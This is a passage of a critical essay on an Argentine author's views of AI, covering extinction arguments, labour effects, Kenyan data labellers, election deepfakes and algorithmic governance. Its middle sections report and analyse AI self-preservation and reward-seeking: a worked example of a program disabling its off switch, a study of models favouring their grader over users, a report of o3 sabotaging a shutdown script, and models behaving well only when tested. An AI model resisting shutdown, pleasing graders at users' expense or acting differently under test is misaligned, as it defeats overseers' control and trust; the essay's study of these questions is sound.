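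He doesn't say which assumptions are mistaken, but one can fill in the argument. People want power and fear death because they descend from animals that competed to survive. Programs have no such ancestry, so whoever expects them to want power is imagining them as human. This habit is hard to resist because companies encourage it. Pérez (2024), in *La IA entre nosotros*, from the same journal issue as Blanco's article, argues that engineers design these machines so that we can deal with them successfully only if we attribute beliefs and desires to them. We then forget that somebody designed them. "Surpassing human intelligence" is also a doubtful phrase. Kelly, in the passages that Stiegler discusses, denies that intelligence is a single scale with mice near the bottom and geniuses at the top. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it has put thousands of acorns.

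This is a good answer to *The Terminator*, but it misses the argument that most worries researchers, which Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument applies to any goal-directed system, meaning one that chooses actions by how likely they are to bring about some result. Almost any result is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, keeps the same goal, and gets more money, computers or access. Philosophers call these instrumental goals. Bostrom adds that a very capable system could have practically any final goal, so one can't count on it to become wise or kind as it becomes clever.

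Suppose the library of Villa Rosa, the invented town from the misprint example, has a program that scans 1,000 pages of old newspapers a day for ten days and picks whichever plan gives the highest expected number of pages. There is a 30% chance that the staff will switch it off after the first day. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected total is 1,000 + 0.7 × 9,000 = 7,300 pages. If it spends half a day disabling the switch and scans for the rest of the time, the total is 9,500. It therefore disables the switch, and neither fear of death nor resentment of the staff is part of the calculation.

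Small changes reverse the result. Disabling the switch yields more pages only if the chance of a shutdown is above about 5.6%, since the half-day spent on it loses 500 pages and a shutdown would lose 9,000. A program also leaves the switch alone if it counts only today's pages, has no information about the switch or can't reach it. The staff could deduct points for tampering, but they would have to think of every form of it, including a polite but misleading email that persuades the director to leave the program running.

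The argument for extinction also assumes a system with a far-reaching goal that people specified slightly wrong, and enough ability to outwit everyone who tries to correct it. People would then be in its way, or would be using resources it could use. Each of these steps is open to doubt, but Blanco can't easily doubt the system's ability, since he expects algorithms to exceed any human mental process, so his whole case has to rest on motive.

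Blanco's own sources weaken his argument about motive. In the lecture from which he took his epigraph, Stiegler defines intelligence as the accomplishment of a goal, and adds that the goal need not be a conscious representation. Pérez quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says the best way to beat a chess computer is to assume that it will choose the most rational move, given the aims of chess. Such a program has no feelings about its queen, but protects it because losing the queen usually loses the game. The submarine comparison also weakens Blanco's argument, because a submarine can sink a ship without swimming. If it doesn't matter whether a machine really thinks, it can't matter much whether it really wants anything.

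### Do trained models have goals?

A defender of Blanco can reply that a language model isn't a chess program. A model fresh from pretraining continues texts, and it is hard to say what result it would be pursuing. Omohundro's argument doesn't answer this serious objection. The objection applies less clearly after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which engineers reward some outputs over others. Experiments have to determine whether this produces goals, and which ones.

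Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, ran such an experiment with OpenAI (Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). A model that does what its users want will normally also get high marks from its grader, the program or person that scores its outputs in training, so its ordinary behaviour can't show which of the two it is trying to please. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

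So training can strengthen a tendency to please the grader at the users' expense, and this doesn't require human emotions. But the run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the models OpenAI sells would behave. Pleasing a grader is also very different from seeking power, and a system that wants good marks may be quite obedient as long as the people who give the marks remain in charge. The study supports the premise Blanco dismisses, that such systems can acquire aims nobody intended, but not the conclusion that they will kill us.

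A 2025 report from Palisade Research on shutdown is more relevant. It said that o3, while working through mathematics problems, sometimes sabotaged a script that was going to shut it down, occasionally even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Critics objected that the model was probably just trying to finish the problems. They may well be right, but the scanning program does the same thing.

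Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to finished models, replacing the grader's wishes with aims such as staying switched on or gaining access to more computers. If the influence of those aims grew from one generation of models to the next, survived safety training and appeared in tasks unlike the training tasks, Blanco could no longer call the question a conceptual mistake. If it stayed negligible while the models became much more capable, he would have a better reason for his calm than the one he gave. Whether people could stop a system that resisted them is a separate question that depends on computer security and how early they noticed the resistance.

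A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers would have to look inside the model to rule that out, but Blanco holds that trained networks are intrinsically opaque. If he is right, nobody can tell from a model's weights that it has no dangerous goal, so he has less reason to be sure that it has none.

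## Work, politics and the systems that could be built instead

Blanco has much more to say about the harm AI does now, at work and in politics, than about extinction. He was optimistic about work at first. When La Voz asked whether Netflix's algorithms replace people, he answered that people and algorithms constantly exchange tasks and that the boundary between them moves. He said that working with a recommender frees people to review its criteria and study what viewers actually do, and that we now have evidence about cultural tastes instead of only opinions.

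Reviewing the criteria is hard because, according to Blanco in the same interview, not even the programmers know them. A reviewer can still check the results, for example by counting how often the system ranks Argentine films low.

A boundary can also move in a way that eliminates jobs. Suppose four people at the Villa Rosa library catalogue old photographs, spending twenty minutes on each one. A program now drafts the entries, and checking one takes five minutes. If the cellar is full of uncatalogued photographs, the four can get through four times as many. If the library still receives the same few hundred a month, one person can do the work and the director can save three salaries. Blanco's description fits both the increased output and the job losses.

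Research from 2025 supports Blanco for most workers, but less so for beginners. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and could rule out average effects above 1%. Some workers had acquired new tasks, such as teachers who now check homework for signs of ChatGPT, which closely matches Blanco's moving boundary. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used American payroll data to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

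A likely reason is that people who already know the job are better suited to checking the program's work, and beginners used to learn the job by doing the work the program now does. A general slump in technology hiring may explain some of the fall. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can take on much longer tasks.

Danish and American payroll data are a poor guide to Argentina, where roughly four in ten workers have informal jobs. Two Argentine economists, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Darío Judzik, wrote a book on the subject together, *Automatizados*. The headline of La Voz de San Justo's *El fin del trabajo, tal como lo conocemos, es posible y probable* ("The end of work as we know it is possible and probable") comes from Levy Yeyati. Judzik is more hopeful in El Marplatense's *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, because present AI mostly lacks empathy, moral discernment and the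 ability to improvise. Both views are forecasts, and Judzik's depends on AI continuing to lack those abilities.

### The people who label the data

In the lecture, Blanco and Ruiz say that thousands of "programmers or reviewers", mostly in Kenya, correct ChatGPT to make it more pleasant to deal with. The original reporting, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), instead describes about three dozen people employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm, to read and label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hatred. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that filters toxic text out of ChatGPT's output. The detector is a statistical classifier in Blanco's sense, but the workers were labelling examples for it, not making ChatGPT more pleasant.

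They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Three of them told Perrigo that Sama expected them to process 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. When Sama ended the contract eight months early, most of the team moved to lower-paid work and the others lost their jobs.

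Blanco's "thousands" may still be correct if it counts everyone who has labelled or rated text for ChatGPT, since OpenAI doesn't name its contractors. "Mostly in Kenya" looks like a generalisation from the best-reported case. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* quotes a description of the industry's workforce as "spread across much of the Global South". Blanco is more careful in his article, where he mentions thousands of workers who reduced offensive language or improved conversations, but doesn't mention Kenya.

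He doesn't say who should pay these people properly. The Basque writer Ekaitz Cancela, speaking in Córdoba, told La Voz that the writers, artists and musicians whose unpaid work trains the models should receive a universal income, provided that data become a common good instead of the property of Silicon Valley companies. Universities could then train reliable models on the data they produce. Cancela doesn't say where the money would come from. If the data belong to everybody, companies can presumably use them too, so the state would need a tax or a licence fee. The Kenyan labellers, who create no content, would get nothing unless somebody widened the scheme.

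### Handing over the mind's work

According to Blanco, computing began with the founding myth that machines would free the mind from repetitive tasks. He thinks people's current interactions with AI tend to do the opposite by encouraging repeated behaviour and weakening the attention that new ideas need. A recommender system can have this effect because it learns from what someone has watched, suggests more of the same, and then learns from the viewing those suggestions produced.

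Miguel Benasayag, an Argentine-born doctor and psychologist who went into exile in France in 1978, takes a darker view. He told Liaudat (2024), in *We are witnessing a massive delegation of brain functions to machines*, that people have always handed brain functions over to tools, but the brain used to have time to put the freed regions to other uses. Writing, for instance, came to use regions that people once used to read signs in nature. He thinks digital machines are taking over too much too fast.

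His main evidence is a study of new taxi drivers, one group in Paris who drove with GPS and another in London who drove without it. After three years, he says, the deep brain structures that map space and time were poorly developed in the Paris drivers but not in the London ones. The comparison is weaker than he makes it sound, because the groups differed in city as well as in GPS use, and London taxi drivers have to memorise thousands of streets to get a licence. Even at face value, it shows that the Paris drivers didn't develop something, not that they lost it. The most important question for Benasayag's theory is whether they used the spared effort for anything else, which the study as he describes it doesn't address.

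The two men disagree about digitisation itself. Benasayag says that it always cuts the continuous world into separate points, whatever the program, and that living things don't relate to the world in this way. Blanco thinks it adds layers on top of the world and makes new operations possible. A scanned newspaper fits Blanco's view, because a historian can search it in seconds and the paper copy is still there. If the library then throws the paper away, the example fits Benasayag's view better. Much therefore depends on how people use the technology, and Benasayag himself says that the algorithm as such isn't to blame.

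### Which programs are at fault?

Blanco makes the same point when he accuses critics of "the algorithm" of a fallacy of composition. Strictly, that fallacy is inferring that a whole has a property because its parts do, such as concluding that a wall is light because every brick is light. Blanco means something closer to a hasty generalisation from some programs to all of them.

To avoid it, he separates three levels. The first covers whatever is true of all computing, and the second covers the products of machine learning. The third covers what he calls, after John Johnston, *computational assemblages*, meaning a computational system together with the ideas and setting that give it its social meaning. He argues that bias, manipulation, disinformation and the capture of attention belong to the third level and aren't inherent in algorithms, nor even, "to a certain extent", in machine learning.

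Two banks could use the same trained program to predict which borrowers will fall behind. One might refuse those people a loan, while the other lends to them but rings early to offer easier terms. The same program would then be part of two different assemblages. But if the training data come from decades in which loan officers treated one neighbourhood worse than another, both banks inherit the distortion. It is even harder to blame the setting for repetition of the past, since training means fitting a program to what has already happened. Blanco's claim therefore depends heavily on its qualifier, "to a certain extent".

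His example of the fallacy is "algorithmic governmentality", a term from the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns. *Governmentality* is Michel Foucault's word for the ways those in power steer people's conduct. Blanco finds the concept useful but thinks "algorithmic" suggests that every algorithm governs people like this. He proposes "governmentality based on machine learning in the Capitalocene" (the age shaped by capital), and admits the original is catchier.

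The charge is fair against many readers of Rouvroy and Berns, but hardly against Rouvroy and Berns themselves. Their 2013 article defines the term as the automated collection and analysis of very large amounts of data to anticipate behaviour and act on it in advance, which already excludes most programs.

Blanco's replacement is also too narrow. In the lecture he describes PageRank, the algorithm Google was founded on. It ranks a page by the links that lead to it, and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. People wrote that rule by hand and it involves no training, but it still repeats the past, because highly ranked pages are easier to find, so they attract more links and rank higher still.

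Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did worse damage with simple arithmetic and no classifier. From 2015 the government took a benefit claimant's annual income, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back.

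Such cases don't undermine Blanco's main conclusion, that things could be otherwise. Ministers chose the averaging, which the arithmetic did not require. In the lecture he uses the same reasoning against the claim that computers are inherently right-wing and favour neoliberalism. Large companies use their position to build technology that strengthens it, he says, and critics then mistake the effect for the cause. Benasayag, by contrast, calls the new neoliberalism "absolutely consubstantial" with the algorithmic world. Blanco advises left-wing and popular movements to learn to design digital systems. He argues that those who contrast real politics in the streets with the politics of trolls online are fooling themselves, because digital systems are now present in the streets too.

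### Two candidates who did not say it

Blanco opened the lecture with examples of how others had already used AI. During Ecuador's 2023 election, he says, a doctored video showed the candidate Luisa González proposing to decriminalise fentanyl for personal use. The video disappeared from almost all networks the day after the vote, which Daniel Noboa won. Blanco found an article that compared the original with the fake, but commenters below it, perhaps bots, rejected the correction.

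He doesn't name that article, so the details rest on his word. They are plausible, because forgers did target González later. Primicias' *Así se usó la inteligencia artificial para desinformar en la campaña electoral* reports that in the 2025 campaign a manipulated video had her praising Nicolás Maduro. *Deepfakes en las elecciones ecuatorianas de 2025* (2025) mentions a fake targeting her opponent, Noboa, in which a false Deutsche Welle presenter hinted at corruption in his government. Voters could also be misled without AI. In August 2023 González herself shared footage of a hospital drill as if it showed a real contract killing, according to Primicias' *Luisa González difunde el video de un falso sicariato en un hospital* (2023).

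The Uruguayan case is better documented. On 13 October 2024, two weeks before the first round of the presidential election, the television programme *Santo y Seña* seated an AI-generated Yamandú Orsi beside a rival candidate, Andrés Ojeda, who was there in person. The AI Incident Database records that Orsi had declined to appear and had not given permission. (Blanco prepared his examples after a journalist rang him about this broadcast, so the lecture can't be earlier than mid-October.)

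Blanco says that the programme admitted only at the end that this was not the real Orsi, and that anyone who missed the admission might have thought they were watching him lose a debate. He doesn't mention that the channel told the newspaper El Observador, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, that it would make the use of AI clear and play the original recordings to show that it had not invented Orsi's statements. If it did so, the avatar spoke Orsi's real words in a conversation that never took place. That still deceives anyone who sees only a short clip, as Orsi's party feared. Orsi won the run-off in November, so the stunt didn't lose him the election.

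Blanco also mentions Indian companies that made avatars of candidates who had recorded their own voice and image for the purpose. The technique is much the same as in Montevideo, but these candidates had consented. His idea of the assemblage is most useful here because it directs attention to consent and labelling, which a law can regulate.

### Better settings, or better machines

Blanco ends his article with two remedies that he considers compatible. The first keeps current machine learning and changes what surrounds it. He wants assemblages that combine free technology, more transparent links between people and programs, and progressive political values.

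Some of this is feasible. A university can download the weights of a capable model and run it on its own machines, where its students' data would stay. Cancela suggests a system that recommends articles, podcasts and books to students. Its designers could count a suggestion as a success when a student finishes something on an unfamiliar subject, rather than when the student stays online longer. That would directly counter the repetition Blanco complains of. But free technology isn't automatically transparent, since weights that anyone may download are as hard to interpret as secret ones. The university would also have to publish the training data and the definition of success, and pay for computers and staff. "Progressive values" are not a technical property, and a conservative party could use the same software.

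Blanco told La Voz that no country's law adequately protects the data Netflix collects, though Europe's comes closest, and that the dispute is "more cultural than legal". Robodebt suggests that he underrates the law, because it took a court case to stop the averaging even though anyone could understand what was wrong with it.

The second remedy is to find new technical foundations. Blanco draws on Edward Ashford Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, who argues that humans and computational systems change each other and can develop together, a process Lee calls co-evolution. Blanco imagines systems that are no longer opaque, have access to their own code, and let people reshape their technical surroundings from within. He doesn't discuss the fear that AI with access to its own code could improve itself. He accepts that engineers might have to rebuild many existing systems and that development would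 slow down. His model is David Hilbert's attempt to put mathematics on new foundations, which is an odd choice because Gödel and Turing showed that Hilbert's programme could not succeed as planned.

Nobody has built such foundations, and opaque systems are far ahead at many tasks. In translation and speech recognition, engineers spent decades writing rules by hand, then largely gave them up because training worked better. Few people would accept a worse translator in exchange for rules they could understand. A company that slowed down alone would lose its customers, so the remedy would need backing from the law or from a large buyer such as the state.

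The lead is much smaller in some of the decisions that matter most to citizens. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on 137 pieces of information, but a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. That formula also came from data, so a trained system need not be opaque, although it can still pass on any bias in the records. For bail, benefits and taxes, a state could reasonably insist on programs whose reasons a citizen can read, and lose little accuracy.

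Opaque systems may make Blanco's second path easier. A model could write a benefits calculator along with a proof that it follows the rules, in a form that a computer could check, as Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. The ministry would then run only the calculator. Proofs of that kind used to take experts years, which is a large part of why progress on this path has been slow. Somebody would still have to choose the rules, and the check wouldn't catch bad ones. Robodebt's program could have passed it, because it averaged incomes exactly as its makers intended.
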